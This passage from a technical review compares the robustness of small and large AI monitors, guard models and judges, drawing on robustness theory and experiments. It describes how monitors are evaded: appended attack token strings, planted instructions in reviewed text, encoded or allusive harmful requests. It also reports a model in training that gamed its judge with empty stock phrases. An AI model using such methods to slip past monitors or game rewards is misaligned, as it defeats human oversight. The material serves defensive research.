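Bubeck and Sellke compared their formula with the digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues, in which accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula gives 1 to 10 million parameters. They call this comparison highly speculative. They used the same reasoning to suggest that a robust classifier for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks trained robustly for ImageNet at the time had at most about a billion.

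The theorem applies only to models whose training error is below the noise level, the part of the error that no rule based on the input could remove. By the formula, a linear probe that met this condition would have too few parameters to be robust. With 4,000 training examples and 4,096 activations, the probe has 4,097 parameters, so the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant would be about 63. Keeping the constant near 1 would take about 16 million parameters.

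For example, suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and 5% of them are wrong at random. The noise level, measured as mean squared error, is 0.19. A monitor that always outputs the true label disagrees with every mislabelled example, which gives it an error of 0.20. This is above the noise level, so the theorem places no limit on the monitor. To get below 0.19, a model has to reproduce some of the labelling mistakes. A linear probe usually does not reproduce them, especially when training penalizes large weights, although an unpenalized probe of this width could. The theorem therefore does not show that small monitors are fragile. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer might avoid its conclusion by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level.

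Even when the theorem applies, it shows only that the output changes steeply somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can match all the labels while its average squared slope is exponentially small. A large Lipschitz constant therefore does not mean an attacker can easily disguise a typical harmful request.

Isoperimetry is also a strong assumption, and nobody has shown that a language model's activations satisfy it. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that on more general data, a number of parameters proportional to n, not nd, may be enough. The probe in the example already has that many. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later extensions, including one to the loss functions commonly used for classification. Another extension covers any data within a bounded region, but its lower bound can be as weak as n^(1/d). For 4,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions,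 this is about 1.002, which is hardly a restriction.

Developers often make small models by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Where the law holds, distillation does not avoid it. Bubeck and Sellke show that the large model's size improves the small model's bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Larger models and misleading examples

A recent theorem applies to language models more directly, though still in a very simplified form. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each task is to predict numbers by linear regression from N examples, and the model is a single layer of linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism in real language models. The adversary shifts the distribution of tasks by a distance ρ. The model's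 expected loss then rises by at most about

C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N

where m is the width of an attention head, d is the number of input dimensions and C₁ and C₂ do not depend on m, N or ρ. For a given tolerable loss, the shift that the model can safely withstand grows at least as fast as √m, so quadrupling the width doubles the guaranteed safe distance.

Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the remaining questions are about the assumptions and what follows from them. The benefit of size comes from assuming that a model's sensitivity to the task falls in proportion to √(d/m). The theorem gives wider models a better guarantee but doesn't show that narrow ones fail. Both constants also shrink when the model relies more on its prior expectations and less on the examples, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a smaller effective capacity.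 The theorem therefore favors models that have wider heads but fit their examples less freely, so whether more capacity helps depends on which kind of capacity is meant.

In simulations with widths from 4 to 1,024, the safe distance grew as m to the power 0.453, close to the predicted 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then tested 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters on two-way classification, flipping some of the labels in the prompt's examples. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which a model still got 70% of its answers right. With eight examples in the prompt, this share was 0.44 for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.51 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.59 for the one with 3 billion.

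Parameter count did not predict the results reliably. With four examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.60 and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 0.57. A Cerebras model with 590 million parameters scored 0.30, while one with 1.3 billion and the same head width scored 0.20. Accuracy without flipped labels predicted the results much better, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of that correlation follows from the definition of the safe share, since a model that is less than 70% accurate with correct labels has none.

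When more than half of the examples carry the wrong label, scores are also hard to interpret as robust learning, because a model that answers correctly must be using something other than the examples, such as knowledge from its training. A model can therefore score well by ignoring the examples in its prompt. The test also differs from an attack on a monitor, where the adversary controls the text under review but not the instructions for classifying it.

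### When a simple class has to be combined

In learning theory, low capacity has a clear advantage when there is no attacker. If a class of classifiers has a finite VC dimension, a learner with enough examples can safely choose any member that fits them. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this fails under attack, even for some classes with a VC dimension of at most 1.

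Their construction takes a set of points and lets the attacker move each one within its own small neighbourhood. Every classifier labels the original points correctly but has blind spots, which are locations inside some of the neighbourhoods where it gives the wrong label. No two classifiers share a blind spot, so the class cannot shatter even two points. But for every possible selection of neighbourhoods, some classifier has blind spots in exactly those. Knowing that a classifier is robust around the training points therefore doesn't help predict whether it is robust around the others.

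For any number of training examples, Montasser and colleagues construct a class of classifiers with a perfectly robust member. Given that many examples, any method that must choose from the class has at least a 1 in 7 chance of picking a classifier that the attacker can fool on more than an eighth of inputs. They then combine these classes into a single class of VC dimension at most 1, for which no number of examples is enough for such a method to reliably choose a robust classifier.

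A predictor from outside the class solves this problem. In the basic construction, a majority vote of any three different classifiers is robust because no two of them share a blind spot. Montasser and colleagues prove that a majority vote works for every class with a finite VC dimension. Their method trains members of the class on different subsets of the data, concentrating on altered inputs that earlier members got wrong.

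The number of examples needed can be exponential in the VC dimension. For linear classifiers, it grows at most roughly with the square of the VC dimension. For a probe on 4,096 activations, that bound is on the order of 17 million examples, ignoring constants. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) continues this work with bagging, a standard form of voting in which each classifier trains on a random resample of the data.

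The guarantee is only that the learned predictor will be almost as robust as the best one in the class. In Nakkiran's example of weak coordinates, even the best of the accurate linear classifiers is fragile, so matching it helps little. A low VC dimension helps a developer find a robust rule if the class contains one, but doesn't ensure that it does. Equally, Montasser and colleagues designed their class to be difficult, so their theorem does not imply that linear classifiers have hidden blind spots of this kind.

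### Where less capacity helped

Some experiments do favour simpler models, but they limit capacity through regularization. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, trained strongly and weakly regularized versions of five types of classifier to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The two versions of each type had similar accuracy on unaltered digits, but the strongly regularized one was always harder to fool. Its loss also had a smaller gradient with respect to the input, so a small change to the image raised the loss less.

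Both neural networks in this comparison had two hidden layers of 50 units, so they had the same number of parameters. The result supports the idea that small weights, the third sense of low capacity set out earlier, make a network harder to fool, but it leaves open whether fewer parameters would help. Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradients or complexity between different types of model. A linear classifier with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to fool.

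The same study, by Demontis and colleagues, found that simple models are useful to attackers. Someone without access to a classifier can train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute and hope that the attack also works on the original. Less complex substitutes generally gave better results, because their loss varies less from one training set to another and the attack is less likely to exploit a quirk of the substitute. Strong regularization therefore helps both sides, since it protects a target and also makes a substitute more useful for preparing attacks.

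In *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) varied the number of trained parameters in a two-layer network. They kept the first layer random and fixed, and trained only the N output weights. The correct answer is a linear function of the input plus noise, and the attacker can move each input by a distance of up to ε. With ε = 0.1 and 100 or 1,000 training examples per input dimension, they found settings where the error under attack rose steadily as N grew relative to the number of examples. When ε was close to zero, the largest networks could have the lowest error.

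Their most striking result is that, for attacks with ε = 1 or more, every adversarially trained network in their plots did worse than a model that always predicts zero. This is less relevant to monitoring because attacks that large can change the correct answer, and the analysis still compares the prediction with the old one. A change of length 1 along the direction that determines the answer moves it by 1, which is as large as its typical variation. With a noise variance of 0.5, even the exact true rule would have a mean squared error of about 2.63 under this attack, compared with 1.5 for always predicting zero. This is like removing the harm from a request and then counting the monitor's changed verdict as a mistake. The results for ε = 0.1 largely avoid this problem.

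Hassani and Javanmard explain why their findings do not contradict Bubeck and Sellke's. A model needs many parameters to fit noisy data both closely and smoothly, but a close fit may be the wrong aim when robustness matters. A smaller model that leaves some training error can have a small Lipschitz constant. A well-regularized linear probe is roughly this kind of model.

In earlier studies, adversarially trained linear models became less robust as they gained parameters. In a linear model, however, each new parameter comes with a new input, so these studies cannot show whether robustness fell because the model was larger or because the attacker had more coordinates to change. The same problem arises when a developer extends a probe from one layer of activations to many.

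### A simple task and a small model

Judging by its title, *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues, 2020) seems to settle the question in favour of small monitors. It replaces a network that sorts CIFAR-10 images into ten classes with ten networks, each of which decides only whether an image belongs to one particular class. The most confident network determines the answer. All the networks had adversarial training, and the comparison used the strongest of three attacks designed for the combined system.

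With small convolutional networks and a limit on the total length of the change to each image, the set of two-class networks classified 55.5% of attacked images correctly, compared with 47.5% for the single ten-class network. With larger networks (ResNets), the gain was only about 1 to 3 percentage points in most comparisons. Under one attack on the largest network, the single classifier was slightly more accurate, at 62.0% compared with 61.4%.

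But Qian and colleagues simplified only the task. Each two-class network kept the full architecture of the ten-class one, so the combined system had roughly ten times as many parameters. Its advantage is therefore not evidence that smaller models are more robust. It also doesn't show that adding parameters is enough, since a single ResNet-50 was no more robust than the smaller ResNet-18 under the same attack (61.4% and 61.7%).

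Another of their experiments varied the task while keeping the ResNet-18 architecture fixed. They trained versions with two to ten labels, merging the remaining classes into one, and tested them all on whether an image belonged to the same chosen class. The versions trained with two or four labels were clearly more robust than those with six to ten. Without adversarial training, accuracy on unaltered images improved slightly with more labels. Qian and colleagues conclude that detailed labels can improve ordinary accuracy but reduce robustness.

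A small model, which can represent only simple rules, may do well on a simple task, where a simple rule gives the right answer. But making the model smaller does not make its task simpler, and an attacker can make the task harder. Small networks could handle the digits that Mądry and colleagues used until an attacker could change every pixel by 0.3, and a model needed Nakkiran's hard function only once an attacker could remove the clue. A developer therefore has to judge the difficulty of a monitor's task on the inputs that an attacker can produce, not on the training examples.

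Preparing the input differently can make the task simpler again, as rounding did in Nakkiran's first example. Schmidt and colleagues proved that on similar data linear classifiers need many more examples to become robust than to become accurate, unless the inputs are rounded first. They added a similar step to a network for reading handwritten digits, which are mostly pure black and white, and its robustness against changes of 0.1 per pixel nearly matched the best then known. A large language model might likewise simplify a linear probe's task by turning many wordings of one request into similar activations.

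Most monitors already give a two-way verdict, so they have that part of the advantage whatever their size, but they differ in how much the verdict has to cover. Anthropic's weapons probe has a much narrower task and far fewer trained parameters than a guard model that enforces a whole content policy. If the probe turned out to be harder to fool, either difference could be the reason, so a fair comparison would also have to match the breadth of the policy.

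## Robustness and parameter count in language-model monitors

Theory doesn't settle whether a small monitor is easier or harder to fool than a large one, so the question needs experiments that vary only the classifier's size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiments to this.

### The same attacks on classifiers of many sizes

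Howe and colleagues used two families of open language models, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Pythia comes in ten sizes, all trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens. As classifiers, the Pythia models have between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models have between 0.5 and 14 billion. To turn each model into a classifier, the researchers replaced its last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a label. They then trained the classifier on 20,000 examples of its task.

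Two of the six tasks, spotting spam and telling positive film reviews from negative ones, were ordinary text classification. Two others used pairs of replies that people had compared for helpfulness or harmlessness. The last two, deciding whether two passwords match and whether one word is longer than another, were artificial.

All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. The simplest keeps trying random tokens. A stronger one uses the classifier's gradients to choose tokens, so the attacker needs the weights. The third builds its string one token at a time and needs only the classifier's outputs. The attack success rate counts only texts the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

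The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, increasing the size from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters raised the attack's success rate. On word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 classifiers were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. Only the spam results give any support to the argument for small monitors, and only over part of the size range.

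This experiment meets most of the conditions of a fair test. Classifiers of every size had the same inputs and training examples, and the attack adapted to each one. Clean accuracy on spam was at least 98% for the smallest Pythia classifier and 99% for the largest, which leaves little room for a difference in false alarms. On film reviews, the smallest classifier was worse at the task itself, with 86% clean accuracy compared with 95.5% for the largest. It may have classified many reviews correctly by only a small margin, and the attack could easily flip those classifications.

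Equal effort is hard to define across classifier sizes because each attack step runs the classifier, so the same number of steps takes more compute against a larger one. Larger Pythia classifiers also took more steps to fool, whereas Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number. An attacker with a fixed amount of compute is therefore worse off against a larger classifier, even when it takes no more steps to fool.

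### Size after adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against attacks. In each round they attacked 200 training examples, added the altered versions to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from unaltered texts. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for classifiers of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually held steady or improved, so the small classifiers did not become robust by giving every text the same label, as Mądry and colleagues' smallest digit networks had done with images.

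Larger classifiers needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured both trends by reanalysing the data under a preregistered plan. The target was an attack success rate of at most 10%, with clean accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. On spam, the computation needed to reach this target grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, and the number of training examples fell as N^−0.42. These trends imply that the largest model in the reanalysis, with 2.6 billion parameters, needs about 33 times as much computation as a model with 7.6 million parameters and about a twelfth as many examples.

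These exponents are uncertain because the training procedure changed with size. The smallest classifier was trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, which Canale thinks probably inflated the computation used to train the small ones. Among the four smallest sizes, which shared a procedure, the exponent for computation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.37 to 0.87). Even so, the main estimate suggests that a developer who can generate plenty of attacks will need less computation to harden a small classifier than a large one.

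A monitor also has to withstand attacks it was not trained on. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia spam classifiers against attack strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the string placed 90% of the way through. Large classifiers kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no size was reliably robust, though this test used only one training run per size. The 90% result is good evidence for larger monitors, because real attackers can choose where to put their text.

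Small classifiers did better in one transfer test. Training against random tokens lowered the gradient-based attack's success rate on small classifiers from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large classifiers less. However, Canale found that this training never brought the success rate down to the 10% target for a classifier of any size; the lowest rates were between 15% and 35%. Training against the gradient-based attack brought every spam classifier in the reanalysis to the target, so the choice of training attack mattered more than size.

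For each size of spam classifier, Howe and colleagues also plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender has used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles its computation, the attacker must double its own to maintain that success rate. Every slope was below 1, so the attacker can keep up with a smaller proportional increase. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker would need only about 41% more computation each time the defender doubled its own.

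Larger classifiers shift the whole line in the defender's favour. If this trend continued, a large enough classifier would take more compute to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation from the sizes tested, and a better attack could change the slopes.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Training a model on a judge's rewards constantly pushes it towards whatever the judge accepts. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report noticing this problem when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, was supposed to compare each answer with a correct reference answer. The model in training came to produce stock phrases that announce a solution without giving one, and the judge accepted about 90% of them.

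Zhao and colleagues then tested many judges on ten answers with no content, including punctuation marks and stock phrases, across five question sets. A judge's miss rate is the share of these answers that it accepts. They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each judge agreed with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 2,500 ordinary answers. Kappa is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree.

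The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest miss rate in its family. But its kappa was 0.10, and it was right 55% of the time on a separate judging benchmark. It rejects empty answers because it barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones, much like a monitor that flags everything.

All the larger Qwen2.5 models had a kappa of at least 0.81, but their miss rates were high at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, low at 7 and 14 billion, and high again at 32 and 72 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model accepted 12.6% of empty answers and the 72-billion-parameter model accepted 66.8%, although their kappas were similar (0.85 and 0.89). This is the clearest case so far of a competent smaller monitor being harder to fool. Meta's Llama 3 does not show the same pattern, as its 8- and 70-billion-parameter models accepted 76.9% and 80.6% of empty answers.

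Zhao and colleagues suggest that the largest models solve the question themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the answer they are supposed to judge. Hiding the question gives this idea some support, since it lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's miss rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. But on a collection of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

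The prompt also accounts for much of the difference between the two sizes. When Zhao and colleagues asked the judges to reason step by step and took the majority verdict of five attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model's miss rate rose to 40.4% and the 72-billion-parameter model's fell to 50.9%. This reduced the gap from 54 points to about 10.

Training made an even larger difference. Other researchers had already fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 graded answers, and the resulting judge accepted only 1.1% of the empty answers. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 negative examples, each containing just the first sentence of a worked solution and none matching the test phrases. Their judge accepted 0.1%, and its kappa was 0.91, the same as without the extra examples. A 32-billion-parameter judge with the same training accepted 0.8%.

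The small judge became much harder to fool than its teacher, the 72-billion-parameter model that had graded the original 160,000 answers. Some of the drop from 12.6% to 1.1% may come from the prompt, since the fine-tuned judges used different instructions from the untrained model. The prompt stayed the same for the further drop to 0.1%.

These miss rates come from a fixed list of answers, which is a weaker test than an adaptive attack. Zhao and colleagues showed how an attacker could extend the list by searching a large text collection for phrases similar to ones that already worked. GPT-4o accepted one of the new phrases for half of the school arithmetic questions. They report this search only for GPT-4o. The trained judge's 0.1% miss rate therefore shows that it resists one kind of empty answer, including examples it had not seen, but not that it resists an attacker looking for its weaknesses.

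### Small and large guards on unseen prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports that smaller guard models were more accurate than larger ones within two families. Young tested ten guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 harmful and harmless prompts. Google's ShieldGemma was 62.4% accurate with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion. Llama Guard 3 was 59.9% accurate with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. Young hypothesizes that smaller guards overfit less to their training data and so generalize better.

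Young tested generalization on 145 new prompts, many of which present a harmful request as business or research. The small Llama Guard 3 classified 51% of them correctly and the large one 24.8%. But 135 of these prompts are harmful, so a monitor that flags everything would score 93%, far above every guard in the study.

The small Llama Guard 3 gains from this imbalance because it flags far more prompts, whether or not they are harmful. Across the full test, it flagged 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the large version. The sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate, used earlier for Latent Guard, is 0.78 for the small version and 0.81 for the large one, while random guessing would give 1. Both performed poorly at these settings, and most of the small version's apparent advantage came from its lower threshold.

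The ShieldGemma comparison is fairer because both versions wrongly flagged only about 5% of harmless prompts. On the full test, the small version caught 45% of harmful prompts and the large one caught 32%. On the new prompts, however, the large version was slightly more accurate (29.7% against 27.6%). The small version's accuracy was 39 points lower on new prompts than on public ones, and the large version's was 28 points lower. If smaller guards overfitted less, the small version's accuracy should have dropped less.

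The wording of the guard's instructions also mattered more than size. Across seven templates, the small ShieldGemma's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a spread of 21 points, whereas the two sizes differed by 8 points. When a comparison uses only one template per guard, the effect of a badly matched prompt can therefore easily look like an effect of size.

### Teaching guards to ignore paraphrase

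A developer can also train a guard directly to give the same verdict on different wordings of the same reply. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with three families of guards, each in a small and a large size. They used a language model to paraphrase replies and discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. A guard gives each version a safety score between 0 and 1. Training pulls all the scores for one reply towards a common target, without any new human labels.

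The choice of training target matters because a guard can become consistent by labelling everything safe. Training towards the average score had roughly this effect, making verdicts more stable but lowering accuracy on a separate safety benchmark. Pinneri and Louizos instead chose a lower target when a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, and a higher one when a few looked much less safe. This raised benchmark accuracy for five of the six guards and barely changed it for the sixth.

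The table gives the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. Each figure is an average over three groups of replies: those the guard had rated confidently safe, confidently unsafe or in between.

| Guard model | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 billion | 50.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 44.5% | 24.7% |
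| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2 billion | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 8 billion | 27.9% | 9.1% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 35.0% | 6.5% |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 29.8% | 15.7% |

Before training, the small guard was less consistent than the large one in all three families, but after training it was more consistent in two of them. Because the experiment tested both sizes of each guard before and after training, an analysis of variance can divide the variation among the twelve figures between training, family and size. Training accounts for about 67% of the variation and the guard's family for 25%. Size accounts for less than 6%, even including its interactions with the other two factors.

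That calculation covers only a four- to eightfold difference in size, whereas Howe and colleagues' smallest and largest Pythia classifiers differ by a factor of about 1,500. The paraphrases were natural rewordings, not attempts to fool a guard. Some may have changed the meaning, which would make a changed verdict correct. In a separate check, about 64% of the sentence pairs that the filtering model classified as equivalent were close enough in meaning by human ratings, though this share was higher when only the model's most confident judgments were accepted.

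Pinneri and Louizos also rewrote the replies in styles absent from training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Training made each of the six guards less likely to change its verdict on replies it had rated confidently unsafe. After training, the share of these verdicts that changed was 27% for the small Llama Guard 3 and 37% for the large one, 25% for the small ShieldGemma and 18% for the large one, and 17% for both sizes of Granite Guardian. Training also made three of the six guards more likely to flag replies they had rated confidently safe, so some of this robustness came with more false alarms.

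### How much size explains compared with training

Size can look unimportant in a mixed collection of models because the models differ in many other ways. Parameter count was a poor predictor in Zhang and colleagues' in-context learning tests. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, found no significant link between size and jailbreak success among seven chat models, but seven is too few to settle the matter. Comparisons within one family are more informative. *TRACE* reports that larger guards in the same family were consistently better at detecting harmful content. It also compares two guards of the same size built on the same base model, and the better one may have done better because it had more training data.

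Young found that guards of the same size can differ widely in accuracy. The four guards with 8 billion parameters scored from 51% to 91% on the public prompts, but the range narrowed to between 24% and 47% on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard fell the most, from 91% to 34%. Young suspects that guards had seen some of the public prompts, or very similar ones, in training. Much of a guard's score on a familiar benchmark may therefore come from its training data, and the guard may be worse at recognizing new attacks.

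*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) separates size from training more directly. It tests Qwen3Guard on inputs unlike the prompts and replies it usually checks, such as logs of an AI agent's actions and cases that a guard must judge by a policy supplied with the input. Performance is measured by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful inputs that a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On three benchmarks, the 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 23.6 out of 100 and the 4-billion-parameter version averaged 28.9.

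Pham and colleagues then retrained the smaller version on 1,000 cases, each presented in several formats, including a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. Its average score rose by 45 points to 68.7, compared with a gain of 5 points from using the larger model. Its score on ordinary prompts and replies hardly changed. Without the part of the training objective that pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case, the average was about 20 points lower, so the training method mattered as well as the examples.

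After retraining, increasing the guard's size to 4 or 8 billion parameters brought only small further gains. But these tests changed the format of the input without involving an attacker. A larger guard might still be more robust when an attacker changes tactics, as Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers were when the position of the attack string changed.

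## Monitors that understand less than the model they check

Another argument for weak monitors concerns their capability instead of their size. A capable monitor can believe a claim that a safety team has approved a text, or obey an order to label the text harmless. According to this argument, a sufficiently weak monitor can't be fooled in either way because it doesn't understand claims or orders.

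### Instructions planted in the text under review

Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model is only supposed to process. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) illustrates the argument with a model that has learned only to translate. Such a model will probably translate a planted command because it can do nothing else with it. A model that follows arbitrary instructions may carry the command out. In the paper's tests, which date from 2022, larger GPT-3 models generally obeyed planted commands more often, although the small Babbage model seemed more vulnerable than the larger Curie.

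The best evidence comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the eleven winning tasks. In one, the model has to repeat or capitalize sentences. The prompt includes an instruction not to follow any commands in those sentences, along with several worked examples. The last sentence is a command, such as to list the seven dwarves, and the correct response is to repeat or capitalize it.

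The contest scored this task by loss, which is high when a model gives the correct copy a low probability. The smallest models had a high loss because they could not even copy text. Loss fell as training compute grew to about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, then rose in every model family. McKenzie and colleagues think the larger models had started to follow the planted commands.

The weakest models therefore resisted the commands only because they failed at everything, like the 0.5-billion-parameter judge that rejected empty answers because it could hardly judge. Models in the middle of the range did best. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per training token, a model with 0.6 billion parameters reaches the turning point after about 280 billion tokens. Developers now train models of that size on trillions of tokens, so even the smallest current guard models are probably past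 it. McKenzie and colleagues warn that comparing different model families by training computation can mislead, so this is only a rough guide.

This was the only one of the eleven tasks that involved planted commands. In three others, larger models had nearly the opposite fault and followed the prompt too little. For example, when asked to end a famous saying with the word "heavy", they tended to use the familiar ending instead.

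In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the contest's tasks with PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered. Performance on the planted-command task still got worse with size, but it recovered too when the prompt included one solved example from the same task, although the largest model did not do substantially better than the smallest. Wei and colleagues tentatively suggest that medium-sized models can do a distracting task but not the real one, while large models can ignore the distraction.

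More recent comparisons don't show a consistent trend. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) tested three Llama models with no special defence, and the most capable one followed planted instructions most often on every benchmark. Defensive fine-tuning lowered the rate for all three. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models that were good at the ordinary task. The attack success rate rose with model size to 47.0% at 7 billion parameters, then fell to 42.5% at 14 billion. Attacks on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy on the ordinary task succeeded 27.1% of the time. *INFUSE* (2026), which planted instructions in the material that AI agents work with, reports success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

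What a model has learned to do may matter more than how much it understands. *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested models fine-tuned for a single task and never taught to follow instructions in general. Attacks always succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but they succeeded 4 to 10 times less often against the single-task models. Unusual phrasing, other languages and code still misled some of these models, and the ones that did their task better were also easier to mislead.

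A developer can limit what a monitor does without making it small. The classifiers that Howe and colleagues attacked could output only a label, so none of them, whatever its size, could carry out a command planted in its input. Strings of tokens still fooled them. A monitor that cannot carry out commands is therefore protected from one kind of attack, but it is still vulnerable to any input that shifts its score.

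Learning to follow instructions doesn't always make a model easier to persuade, either. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared 23 models with and without instruction training to see whether they abandon correct facts under pressure. The trained version was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, although the effect reversed with model size.

Limited understanding is also a particular problem for a monitor, which should notice planted instructions because they are signs of an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that small models identified planted instructions in web pages 4.8% of the time, compared with 13.8% for large open models, 20.7% for medium ones and 25.1% for closed commercial ones. It also warns against treating a low attack success rate as robustness, since in many cases the model failed to produce usable output.

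### Harm that a monitor cannot read

If a harmful text and a harmless one look the same to a monitor, it has to give both the same verdict, so it either misses the harm or raises a false alarm. An attacker can exploit this whenever the watched model understands a language, a code or an allusion that the monitor does not. The harmful text then passes unrecognized, and the attacker doesn't need to search for a weak point in the monitor.

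In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt concluded from this kind of mismatch that safety mechanisms in general should be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

One possible remedy is to flag everything the monitor cannot read. This can work for encoded text, which even a weak model can recognize as unusual, but it also blocks people who write in a language the monitor never learned. It does not catch allusions, because they use ordinary words and a monitor that misses the second meaning has no reason to flag them. A linear probe avoids part of the problem by using the large model's internal representation of the text.

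*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared six general language models with five specialized supervisors, products for detecting misuse. Its benchmark, BELLS, contains 990 plainly worded prompts, divided into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. Some disguises encode the text, some wrap it in a story, and others come from a language model that repeatedly rewords the request. The general models received only a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

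| Monitor | Type | Plain harmful prompts caught | Disguised harmful prompts caught | False alarm rate | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialized | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | Specialized | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
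| LLM Guard | Specialized | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| LangKit | Specialized | 23.6% | 54.9% | 6.3% | 0.665 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialized | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(Mariaccia and colleagues' summary table labels the two detection rates the other way round, but their breakdown by type of harm fits only this order.)

The other three general models, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.839 and 0.896, so all six beat every specialized product. Each of the two detection rates makes up a quarter of the score, and the other half is the share of plain harmless prompts that the monitor lets through. A monitor that flags everything or nothing would score 0.5, only 0.2 below LLM Guard's 0.700.

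LLM Guard caught most disguised requests but almost no plain ones, which suggests that it detects the disguise instead of the harm. As the argument about unreadable text predicts, both LLM Guard and Prompt Guard failed on simple encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

However, BELLS compares products rather than model sizes, and size doesn't explain all the differences between them. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are mainly meant to detect jailbreaks, so their near-zero detection rates on plain requests partly reflect their purpose. Llama Guard 4, which Mariaccia and colleagues tested only on plain prompts, caught an average of about 63% across eleven types of harm, compared with 75% to 86% for the general models. But it caught 46.7% of requests for expert advice, more than any of the general models (GPT-4 and Mistral Large were next at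 30%), which may reflect a difference in policy more than in understanding.

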